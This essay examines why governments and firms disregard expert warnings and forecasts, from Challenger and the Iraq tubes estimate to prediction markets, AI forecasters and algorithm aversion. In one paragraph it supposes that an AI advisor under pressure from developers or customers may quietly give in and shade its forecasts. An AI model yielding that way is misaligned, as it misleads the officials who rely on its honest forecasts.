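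The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, writing that Iraq's activities did not "add up to a compelling case" for a comprehensive nuclear programme (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). The bureau and the Department of Energy both thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. After the invasion, American investigators found that the dissenters had been right about the tubes and that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme since 1991.

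The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the error, explains how the majority went wrong. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But the analysts asked mainly whether the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge, and when Iraq said they were for rockets, the analysts called this a cover story. By then almost nothing could have changed their minds. The burden of proof had shifted, as it had at Thiokol, and the analysts now wanted evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons.

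An earlier failure had pushed the agencies in this direction. They had missed a large, hidden Iraqi nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991 and were determined not to be fooled again. McCone had reacted similarly to the Cuban error. An institution that has just been badly wrong tends to correct for that particular mistake, whether or not the next question is similar.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' assessments of the tubes, though its remit did not include how policymakers used those assessments. In this case most of the experts rejected the view of a minority, and a president who sided with the majority could say that he had followed expert advice. But counting agencies was a poor way to settle a technical question on which the Energy Department's specialists knew more than most of the other experts.

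The dissent reached the policymakers. The first paragraph of the estimate's key judgements directed readers to the State Department's alternative view. In October 2002 the public got an unclassified version, and when the Carnegie Endowment compared the two, it found that the dissents had disappeared. In a sentence about biological weapons agents, "We judge Iraq has" had also become "Iraq has". These edits were small, and anyone summarising a long AI report for a busy minister could make similar ones without meaning to mislead.

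### Three dismissals in 2025

More recently, the US government has removed several officials after their agencies reported something unwelcome. The officials' superiors and their critics disagree about why.

President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, on 1 August 2025. That morning the bureau had reported weak job growth for July and cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump said the numbers had been rigged to make him and the Republicans look bad, but offered no evidence. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. The commissioner does not compile the figures and sees them only when they are nearly final. The bureau did have a real problem, since fewer employers were answering its surveys and the revisions were unusually large. But large revisions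 are a reason to improve the survey, not a sign of fraud. The bureau's annual check against tax records, published in February 2026, lowered its count of jobs for March 2025 by nearly 900,000, which means its earlier reports had overstated the number of jobs.

In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council, the successor to Kent's board, concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. Analysts at the FBI disagreed in part, because they thought that some Venezuelan officials had helped the gang. The council's conclusion undercut the administration's legal argument for deporting alleged members under a wartime law of 1798. In May the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy. Her office said that she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Critics accused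 her of politicising it herself, and pointed to emails in which her chief of staff had asked for the assessment to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against her or the president.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, in August. Two months earlier, the press had obtained the agency's preliminary assessment that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, which contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had obliterated it. The Pentagon cited a loss of confidence in Kruse, while Democrats in Congress accused the administration of treating intelligence as a test of loyalty. The agency had expressed low confidence in its early assessment, and the CIA's director said soon afterwards that newer intelligence showed damage that would take years to repair.

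McEntarfer's case is the only one in which the person who ordered the dismissal gave the unwelcome numbers as the reason. In the other two, the connection is inferred from the timing and, for the council, from the emails. All three successors could make the same connection, whatever the real motive was. An analyst who expects to lose a job over a finding can often keep the job without falsifying anything, by choosing a milder word or waiting another month for better data.

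### Why famous warnings are misleading

Anyone who reads these histories in a row might conclude that leaders should nearly always listen to their experts. But the cases are famous because of how they ended. Suppose that experts warn against 100 projects, that 20 of the warnings are correct, and that the government ignores them all. Twenty projects fail, and each time an inquiry finds a memo that predicted it. Nobody looks for the other 80 memos. A historian who starts from the failures will find that the ignored experts were right every time, when in fact they were wrong four times out of five. (It might still have been sensible to heed them, if a failure costs much more than a cancelled project.)

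Some of these forgotten cases preceded the Challenger disaster. In July 1985, after damage to an O-ring, NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches, which Mulloy waived six times in a row. All six flights returned safely. Anyone judging those decisions by their results in mid-January 1986 would have concluded that Mulloy was right every time. The risk had been there throughout, but if, say, one flight in ten were going to fail, there would still be about a 53% chance of six successes in a row (0.9⁶).

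Warnings that leaders heed are also missing from the record. If NASA had waited for a warmer day, the shuttle would probably have flown safely, and the engineers might have been remembered for delaying a launch over some soot.

Hindsight also makes the correct warning look clearer than it was at the time. Kent wrote that the reports from Cuba contained something to support or destroy almost any hypothesis. He also warned against analysts who protect themselves by always predicting the worst, because their readers will stop listening before the real emergency. McCone's success can mislead in hindsight too, since his being right about Cuba doesn't show that directors who overrule their analysts are usually right. Smith cites one scholarly study that found "no interesting general lesson" in McCone's success, but that seems too dismissive, because his demand for photographs was good practice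 whether or not the missiles were there.

### Studies that count every case

Measuring how often institutions reject expert advice requires looking at all the advice they received, not just the cases that ended in disaster. This is fairly easy for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote in public on difficult decisions but doesn't have to follow the votes. Daval, Teng, Russo and colleagues (2023) compared the votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's later actions. Its decisions matched 88% of the votes. It approved 97% of the new drugs or uses that a committee had supported, and about a third of those that a committee had opposed. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), who also counted other medical products, found that the agency disagreed with its committees 22% of the time between 2008 and 2015.

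The FDA usually follows its advisors, but in the best-known case it did not. In 2020, none of the 11 members of an advisory committee accepted the main trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as strong enough evidence that it worked, and the agency approved the drug the next year. Neither study shows how often the FDA was right to disagree. The agency also tends to send committees the hard questions, so the rate of disagreement would probably be different for routine decisions.

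Presidents seem to take in more advice than the stories about Vietnam suggest. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) collected the records of 2,685 meetings between US presidents and their foreign-policy advisers from 1947 to 1988. It used the biographies of 1,134 participants to estimate how inclined each was to favour force, and coded more than 2,500 decisions. Presidents made more aggressive decisions when hawks dominated the discussion, even after allowing for the president's own leanings. This is evidence that advice has influence, but it doesn't show whether the advice was accurate. Presidents also decide who takes part. Lyndon Johnson excluded his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, from deliberations on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation.

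Institutions also neglect advice that nobody objects to. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 US cities. Each city had itself tested a change to the way it communicated with residents, such as a reworded letter, yet cities adopted the tested version only 27% of the time. The strength of the results made little difference. The most important factor was whether the city already sent out a letter of that kind. Cities that did adopted the new wording in 67% of cases, because somebody only had to change a template, compared with 12% when the trial had required a completely new communication. A ministry with no objection to a forecast may therefore still fail to act on it, because it has no meeting, form or budget line where the forecast would change anything.

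Experiments can isolate the effect of disliking a finding. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) gave 954 Danish politicians simple figures on how satisfied people were with two providers of a service, such as two schools, and asked which did better. Some politicians saw the providers labelled "A" and "B", and others saw them labelled "public" and "private". In the second group, about nine in ten read the figures correctly when the answer suited their views on privatisation, but only about half did when it didn't. Politicians who received more evidence relied more heavily on their prior attitudes, perhaps because they had more to choose from. The researchers had expected more evidence to overcome the bias.

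Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. They asked policymakers, practitioners and researchers how well they expected a programme to work, showed them results and asked again. People revised their estimates more after good news than after bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. A ministry that reacted to forecasts in this way would become too optimistic even if its advisor were unbiased. Nothing was at stake for the participants in either set of experiments, so the results don't show how a minister behaves when a career depends on the answer, though it seems unlikely that the bias would be smaller.

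### Which of these habits could carry over to AI advisors?

Selective attention will carry over most easily, because it happens in the reader. It may even get worse, since a human team might produce one report on the rail line in a month, but a model can produce thirty in an afternoon, each covering a different scenario. The Danish experiment suggests that officials who receive all thirty will find it easier to keep the opinion they started with. Officials can also shift the burden of proof onto a model. If a minister demands that it prove the line will fail, it will be no better able to meet that demand than Boisjoly was to meet his.

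Pressure works differently on a model than on a human analyst, because a model has no income, career or friendships to protect. McCone, for example, played golf with a general who was one of the draft estimate's main critics. In principle, a model could give a minister the same forecast however many times it was asked. However, developers and customers can alter a model's training or instructions in ways that no superior could alter Boisjoly, and a model under such pressure may give in without arguing as Thiokol's engineers did. The people around the model also still have careers to protect, and they write its questions, choose which answers to forward and condense them for the minister. People in these positions did not pass the O-ring warning on to NASA's top officials, and they would not have passed on a more accurate one either.

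Leaders also reject advice because they doubt the advisor's loyalty. After the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, Kennedy's aides believed that the CIA and the Pentagon had trapped him into it. When they discussed the U-2 flights the following year, they asked whether anybody planning the missions might want to provoke an incident. Their suspicion had a basis, but it also kept them from getting the photographs they needed. A leader can't plausibly suspect an AI model of wanting his job, but he can suspect the company that built it, a foreign government that tampered with it, or the officials who wrote its instructions. Kennedy's aides couldn't test what CIA director John McCone would have advised without his politics, but the ministry can investigate a model more directly. It can give the model old projects with known outcomes, or the same project with the minister's name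 removed, and see whether the forecasts lean one way.

An AI advisor is easier to remove than a human one. Dismissing McEntarfer took a public announcement and led to headlines, a protest from her predecessor and a long argument about a successor. A ministry can replace a model by changing a line in a contract, and outsiders may never notice. Human experts can also give their own account afterward, as Boisjoly did when he testified and Ford did when he wrote the history of his own rejected draft. A discarded model can't provide one unless somebody has kept it along with a record of its forecasts. If somebody has, the ministry can run the next ten projects through both the old model and the new one and compare their forecasts with what happens, which was impossible with any of these experts.

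## Why have accurate forecasts been so little used?

The officials who overruled Boisjoly and the CIA's analysts had no record of how often such warnings came true, so they had to go by their impressions of the people giving them. A forecasting tournament produces that kind of record. US intelligence agencies paid for a large one, and it showed that some ways of forecasting were much more accurate than others. But the forecasts had almost no effect on the reports American policymakers read.

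### How to score a forecast

In a forecasting tournament, organisers ask many people the same questions about future events, such as whether North Korea will test a nuclear weapon before June. Participants answer with probabilities, which they can change as news arrives. In a *prediction market*, the probability comes from trading. People buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of $0.60 implies a chance of about 60%. Anyone who believes the chance is 80% can expect to profit by buying, and their purchases push the price up.

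Most tournaments use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each possible outcome, you take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result, then add up the squares. If the transport ministry's planners give the rail line a 10% chance of failing and it fails, they score (0.1 − 1)² + (0.9 − 0)² = 1.62. If it succeeds, they score 0.02. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5 every time.

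One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 10% chance do happen. If the planners forecast a 10% chance of failure for each of many lines, and 10% of the lines failed, they would average 0.18. If 30% failed, they would average 0.50, no better than someone who said 50% every time. If they had said 30%, they would have averaged 0.42.

More generally, if the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is 2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)². The first term comes from chance, and nobody can avoid it. The second penalizes any forecast other than p. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) calls such a rule "strictly proper", because forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. An official who shades every forecast to please a minister will end up with a worse score.

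### Did amateurs beat analysts with access to secrets?

From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, ran a tournament on world events in which five university-based groups competed to find the best ways of collecting and combining forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It beat its university rivals with Brier scores 30% to 70% lower than theirs, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

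The project trained volunteers to start from base rates, put them in teams, and gave more weight to people with good records. Each year it also grouped the top 2% into elite teams of "superforecasters". *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed accurate two years in a row, whereas scores that were mostly luck should have fallen back towards the average the next year. In Tetlock's slides, *How much better can we get*, superforecasters score about 0.14, equivalent to giving a 74% probability to whatever then happened. Typical forecasters score about 0.39, equivalent to 56%.

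The project's most famous result is that its forecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. This claim first appeared in a November 2013 *Washington Post* column, which cited an unnamed participant. The best evidence for it is a later comparison by IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company Good Judgment, report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the intelligence agencies' classified prediction market on 139 questions. An improvement of that size would, for example, reduce an error score from 0.20 to 0.13, equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome from about 68% to about 75%.

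But the winning method pooled forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. It weighted each forecast by the forecaster's past accuracy and other traits, then pushed the combined estimate towards 0 or 100%. This last step makes sense if the forecasters have different evidence. When several people reach 70% for separate reasons, their reasons together justify more than 70%. The analysts' forecasts came from a market with little trading.

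*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) found that the project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when each group used its own market. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Much of the 34.7% therefore seems to come from how the project combined its forecasts, not from who made them. The analysts were also not necessarily forecasting in their own fields, since a specialist on the Horn of Africa could trade on the price of the rouble. Still, the agencies should have been troubled that volunteers without secret information could match their analysts in the same kind of market.

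It is harder to say whether the classified market beat the agencies' ordinary reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared it with 41 reports and found the market more accurate. The reports used words such as "likely", so the researchers had readers translate the reports' forecasts into probabilities. The readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and those who forecast well themselves also made the reports look more accurate, so the study partly measured the readers' own skill. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, adds that the traders had volunteered and faced much less pressure to account for their answers than analysts who write reports.

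### What the institutions did with the forecasts

An earlier American market never opened. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, where people would trade on political and economic events in the Middle East. The economist Robin Hanson helped design it. In July two senators denounced it as a way of betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. Its accuracy played no part in the decision, since nobody had tested it yet.

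The classified market lasted longer. It opened in 2010 and used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on it. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the market or the tournament. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market. None of the 25 knew of any attempt to include the tournament's polls in a finished report.

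The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, took responsibility for the market but later handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's job was to develop new methods, not to run them, and the funding ended in 2020. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reported that the council planned to pilot a crowd forecasting platform again.

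The market had technical problems too. *Keeping Score* (2021), a white paper by Horowitz, Ciocca, Kahn and Ruhl, points out that a classified market can admit only a limited number of traders and needs automated trading to keep its prices sensible. These problems might explain some of the market's inaccuracy, but not why analysts ignored a source that still seemed more accurate than their reports.

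Britain started its own tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to estimate the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or the retreat of Arctic sea ice. By 2023 it involved 2,000 forecasters, and INFER (2023), a similar American programme, had agreed to compare answers with it on science and technology questions. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, by a former Treasury official who now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, says the UK has closed its internal forecasting market. This is presumably Cosmic Bazaar, but the essay gives no date or reason for the closure.

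In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed third firm. Ford's employees traded on weekly car sales, and Google's traded on questions such as demand for its products and whether projects would finish on time. The markets' squared errors were up to 25% smaller than those of the firms' own experts, although Google's traders were biased towards outcomes that were good for Google. Even so, Google later closed its market.

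### Four explanations for the neglect

Samotin and colleagues sorted their interviewees' answers by obstacle. The most common was bureaucratic politics (60%), followed by decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities (56%) and ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were (48%). Only 8% mentioned opaque methods, and another 8% said the platforms were hard to use.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. They come mainly from a question about how to make future forecasting projects permanent, so they reflect what people would fix, which may differ from what went wrong. An official asked for advice will more readily suggest finding a sponsor than admit that a manager was afraid of being scored. The researchers also counted an answer towards an explanation if even one of them saw a connection.

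One explanation is that the forecasts answered questions decision-makers weren't asking. Interviewees described them as interesting but not immediately relevant, and the former Treasury official found that senior people often didn't know which risks to look at. One interviewee added that most important choices don't depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%. That is true of some choices. In the earlier example, the ministry should pause construction once the risk of failure passes 20%. A forecast that raises its estimate from 30% to 50% doesn't change that decision, but one that raises it from 15% to 25% stops the work. A more accurate forecast is useful only near a threshold, so an institution that hasn't worked out its thresholds can't tell which forecasts it needs.

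The corporate markets count against this explanation, because they forecast sales and deadlines, which managers have to plan around. If relevance were enough, Google would probably have kept its market.

The forecasts may also have been little used because they came as bare numbers. A minister who reads "35%" can't tell whether the forecasters knew about last week's cabinet split, and can't argue with them. The former Treasury official said that a UK minister's private office would probably send back a submission containing a raw percentage as too technical. The 8% figure for opacity probably understates this problem. One interviewee complained that readers struggled with probabilities that came without the reasoning behind them, but the researchers discuss this under lack of interest rather than opacity. When the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most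 answers were about its methods.

Many interviewees thought the platforms were little used because they lacked a powerful sponsor. If a senior official had asked to see the crowd's forecast in every report, analysts would have had a reason to include it. This explanation fits the history of the classified market, which no operational office wanted to own. But it doesn't explain why no senior official wanted the forecasts badly enough to ask for them.

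Hanson argues that accurate forecasts are little used because they threaten managers. A manager whose project is late would like to say that nobody could have seen it coming, but can't do so credibly if a prediction market had put the chance of delay at 80% for months. The interviews offer some support. One interviewee thought mid-level officials would fear a record of where they had been wrong, and another noted that a crowd forecast gives junior and senior analysts equal weight. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, say that in their experience many people in the intelligence agencies resist having the accuracy of their forecasts measured.

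But the interviewees mostly described indifference, whereas people usually fight what threatens them. One former analyst had assumed that the forecasters were bored colleagues without a real job. The American cities that failed to adopt their own successful letters had nothing to fear from them either. They mostly had no existing letter to change, much as the intelligence agencies had no place in their reports for a crowd's forecast.

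Comparing an institution's use of two kinds of forecast could separate some of these explanations. If irrelevance is the main problem, a transport ministry should ignore forecasts about foreign elections and use those about its own railways. If the main problem is that managers feel threatened, it should do the reverse. The existing cases don't settle the matter. The classified market dealt mostly with foreign events, which threatened analysts' standing but no one's own projects, and it still went unused. Google's market covered the firm's own projects and also closed. So neither explanation seems sufficient alone. The explanation that fits the intelligence case best is that forecasts had no place in the routine and nobody senior made one for them, while Hanson's explanation probably matters more when a forecast concerns the manager's own work.

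### How accurate are AI forecasters now?

AI has made good forecasts much cheaper. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander used a system from the company FutureSearch to estimate how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and put the probability at 7%, with a page of reasons and 212 sources. A rival system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

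The same month, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. The test draws some questions from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which no model had done before. The difference was well within the range of chance.

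The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024, and it uses statistics to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with human performance at a single point in the past. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound, and the institute itself says its estimate grows less reliable with time.

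Another difficulty is that forecasters can see the market's current price on the market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated in August that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than this price, and that none had reliably beaten it. A program that just copied the price would therefore have looked excellent. The superforecasters did not reliably beat the price either, so a tie between them and an AI system on these questions shows little about how well either can judge something that no market has priced.

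The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professionals and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (1 December 2026) that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points. A ministry therefore can't assume that any AI system it buys will forecast as well as the best ones.

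A bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to humans and bots, on 20 August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026). De Neufville, a professional forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, and now thinks they are close. The best AI systems and the best people are about equal on short-term questions with clear answers. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't pull far ahead in forecasting geopolitical events, because the remaining errors come mostly from chance that no forecaster can remove. The tie in 2026 is consistent with their prediction, but also with AI pulling far ahead later.

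*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) identifies a gap that matters more to institutions. Decisions depend on *conditional* forecasts, such as whether the line will cover its costs if the ministry builds it and how the region will fare if it doesn't. These are hard to score because only one of the two futures happens, so nobody can check the forecast about building the line if the ministry cancels it. They are also easy to misread. Suppose the ministry will build only if a final passenger count is good. The forecast "if they build, the line will probably succeed" may then be correct because building would be a sign of a good count, but it would be a poor reason to skip the count and start work.

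An AI advisor removes some of the obstacles to using forecasts. It gives its reasons, and officials can ask it about their own project instead of waiting for tournament organizers to choose the question. But it doesn't give forecasts a senior sponsor or make managers more willing to be scored. If institutions still neglect forecasts that are cheap, relevant and well explained, then missing explanations and badly chosen questions can't have been the main problem.

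Accuracy tests can't show whether these forecasts change decisions, because the tests don't record what anyone did after reading a forecast. Traders do act on them. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But a trader can act on a number alone, while a ministry has to change a plan that many people have already agreed to. To show that a forecast had changed its plan, the ministry would need a dated note of what it intended to do before the forecast arrived.

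Alexander also asked the AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a goal to which his movement had recently committed money and energy. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was outside what they were good at, and admitted that this was "a bad look". His reason may be good, since their track records come from shorter-term and more ordinary events. But he had not raised the same objection to the 7% forecast for respiratory infections, which ran to 2040.

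## Do people reject advice because it comes from a machine or because it is unwelcome?

Scott Alexander doubted the AI forecasters when they gave his treaty a 1% or 2% chance, but not when they predicted respiratory infections. Machines made both forecasts, so a general distrust of machines can't explain the difference. The motive is harder to identify when an official rejects a single forecast that the rail line will fail. The official may dislike taking advice from software, or may dislike the answer and would have dismissed a human consultant too. Having a respected engineer check and present the forecast could help if officials distrust machines, but they will probably ignore the engineer too if they dislike the answer.

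### The discovery of algorithm aversion

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared human predictions of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations with those of statistical formulas, and found that the formulas did better. In 2000 Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than people on average. Yet people often kept choosing human forecasts, and researchers' explanations for this rested mostly on anecdotes.

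*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested one explanation, that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person when they see it make mistakes. In the first of five experiments, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers and had to predict how real past students had ranked among their classmates on a measure that combined grades, classmates' respect and early career success. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same application data.

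Three groups practiced on 15 cases and learned the true result after each one. One group made its own forecasts, another saw the model's, and another did both. A fourth group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for all ten new students, and earned a $1 bonus for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. *An example data analysis*, which reworks the published data, gives the number in each group who chose the model.

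| What participants had seen in practice | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) |

Most people were willing to use the model until they had seen how it performed. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both forecasters' results saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it. In two experiments on ranking US states by airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model err also made participants in those experiments less willing to use it, though the effect was smaller.

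Part of the reason may be that people expected too much of the model. In one of the airline experiments, participants who had seen no forecasts thought the model would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it got six. They also overestimated themselves, expecting to get about 17 right, although people got only two. But seeing their own mistakes did not make participants significantly less willing to bet on themselves.

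In the admissions experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned the average participant $1.78, only 40 cents more than the $1.38 from their own, and some people might happily give up that much to back their own judgement. The experiment in which participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's removes that motive. More of them chose the model than when the alternative was their own forecasts, but seeing it err still made them less likely to choose it. Attachment to one's own judgement therefore seems to be part of algorithm aversion, though not all of it.

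This is a problem for an institution that wants to trust its advisor for good reasons. The ministry has to check the advisor's record, and even an excellent record contains mistakes. If the advisor was right about 90 lines out of 100, officials will find ten wrong forecasts, and these experiments suggest that they will give those ten too much weight.

People are more willing to use a model if they can adjust its forecasts. For a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues had 288 people forecast students' scores on a maths test and told them that the available model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 76% did, and when they could replace ten of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. Those who could adjust by ten percentiles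 moved the forecasts by less than five on average. In a further experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so people seem to want some control over the result but not to need much.

A ministry that merely consults an AI advisor already has complete control, because it can ignore the forecast. The kind of aversion that comes from having to surrender a decision should therefore be weaker there than in the admissions experiment. But the freedom that makes officials comfortable with a model also lets them change a 60% chance of failure to 30%. (Whether such changes make forecasts better or worse is a separate matter.)

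### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite result. Across six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, both when estimating quantities from a picture and when making forecasts.

The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. In the admissions experiment, 65% of the participants who had no practice also chose the model. The lay people who preferred algorithmic advice had not first watched the algorithm make a string of errors. They were also mostly comparing it with other people, whereas the admissions participants were comparing it with themselves.

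Experienced professionals who made forecasts as part of their job were an exception. They relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. They discounted its advice more than their knowledge justified, although experts can reasonably give advice less weight than beginners would because they already know more. A ministry's planners resemble these professionals much more closely than they resemble the lay participants.

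Two large meta-analyses published in 2025 examined why the experiments disagree. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies by converting them to a common scale. Both used Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average responses divided by the typical spread of individual responses. In both, a negative *d* means that people responded less favorably to AI than to the alternative, usually a human.

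*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), by Qin, Lu and colleagues, covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It argues that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and also think the task doesn't require attention to them as individuals. When both conditions held, the effect size (*d*) was 0.27 in favour of AI. When either was missing, it was −0.50. If responses follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.50 means that a randomly chosen person judging a human would give a more favourable rating than a randomly chosen person judging AI about 64% of the time. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor to check them for skin cancer, even when an AI is more accurate, because they feel their case is special.

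A minister can likewise feel that a railway is a special case. The advisor forecasts from what happened to other lines, and officials may reply that this one crosses different country, serves a different region and has a better contractor. They could be right, as in the case of the mountain range outside the advisor's tested domain. But people tend to see their own case as special whether or not it is, so the feeling is poor evidence that the advisor has missed something.

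*Not all AI is created equal*, a 2025 review by Zehnle and colleagues, combines 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants over two decades and finds a small average aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21). On the same assumption as before, the human would get the better rating about 56% of the time. Aversion nearly disappeared in the most recent years and was weaker in more realistic studies. People responded more negatively to AI in areas such as transport and public safety than in business and management. A rail forecast is about transport, but producing one is closer to business planning, so it is hard to know which result applies.

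The reviews disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that people appreciate AI more when it has a physical body, while Zehnle and colleagues found that robots get the worst responses. Reviews this large combine studies of restaurant service, medical diagnosis and stock picking, so their conclusions about "AI" in general may depend on which studies they include.

A third meta-analysis suggests why people might express confidence in AI but not follow its advice. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, the American Marketing Association's summary, reports that people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to act on it, but showed no significant preference when they judged it as bystanders. The preference was also weaker when a decision had little personal relevance. This fits the earlier surveys of executives, many of whom were comfortable with AI advice in general,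 although almost none simply followed it when it contradicted them.

If the average dislike of machines is small and shrinking, it probably can't explain most of the resistance an AI advisor will meet. But nearly all of this research compares advice from a machine with advice from a human, and it seldom measures whether people wanted to hear the advice.

### Separating the source from the answer

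An experiment needs four groups to separate these causes. Each group receives either welcome or unwelcome advice, from either a human or a machine. Suppose officials accept 80% of welcome forecasts and 50% of unwelcome ones from consultants, but 70% and 40% from an AI. Their acceptance rate is then 10 percentage points lower for the AI than for consultants, whether or not the forecast is welcome, and 30 points lower for unwelcome forecasts from either source.

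Now suppose that officials accept 70% of the AI's welcome forecasts but only 20% of its unwelcome ones. Acceptance falls by 50 percentage points when the AI's forecast is unwelcome, compared with 30 points when a person's is. Officials would be using the machine as an excuse, raising doubts about it mainly when they disliked the result.

*Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence* (Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) used a design of this kind. According to the Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, 363 business students played hosts renting out a flat by the night. The researchers told them that similar flats had rented for $110 to $170. Each student set a price, and then a human or an AI advisor recommended a higher or a lower one. Every recommendation, even to charge less, would have raised the student's expected income.

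Students were significantly less likely to accept advice to lower the price, but they accepted it somewhat more readily from the AI, so they were not using the machine as an excuse to reject it. The researchers suggest that people consider AI more competent with data. When the advice was favourable and students had asked for an explanation, they were more likely to follow a human, according to Jenkin's summary for the Smith School of Business. People might therefore accept bad news less readily from a consultant than from a model, although this evidence comes from students who had owned an imaginary flat for only a few minutes.

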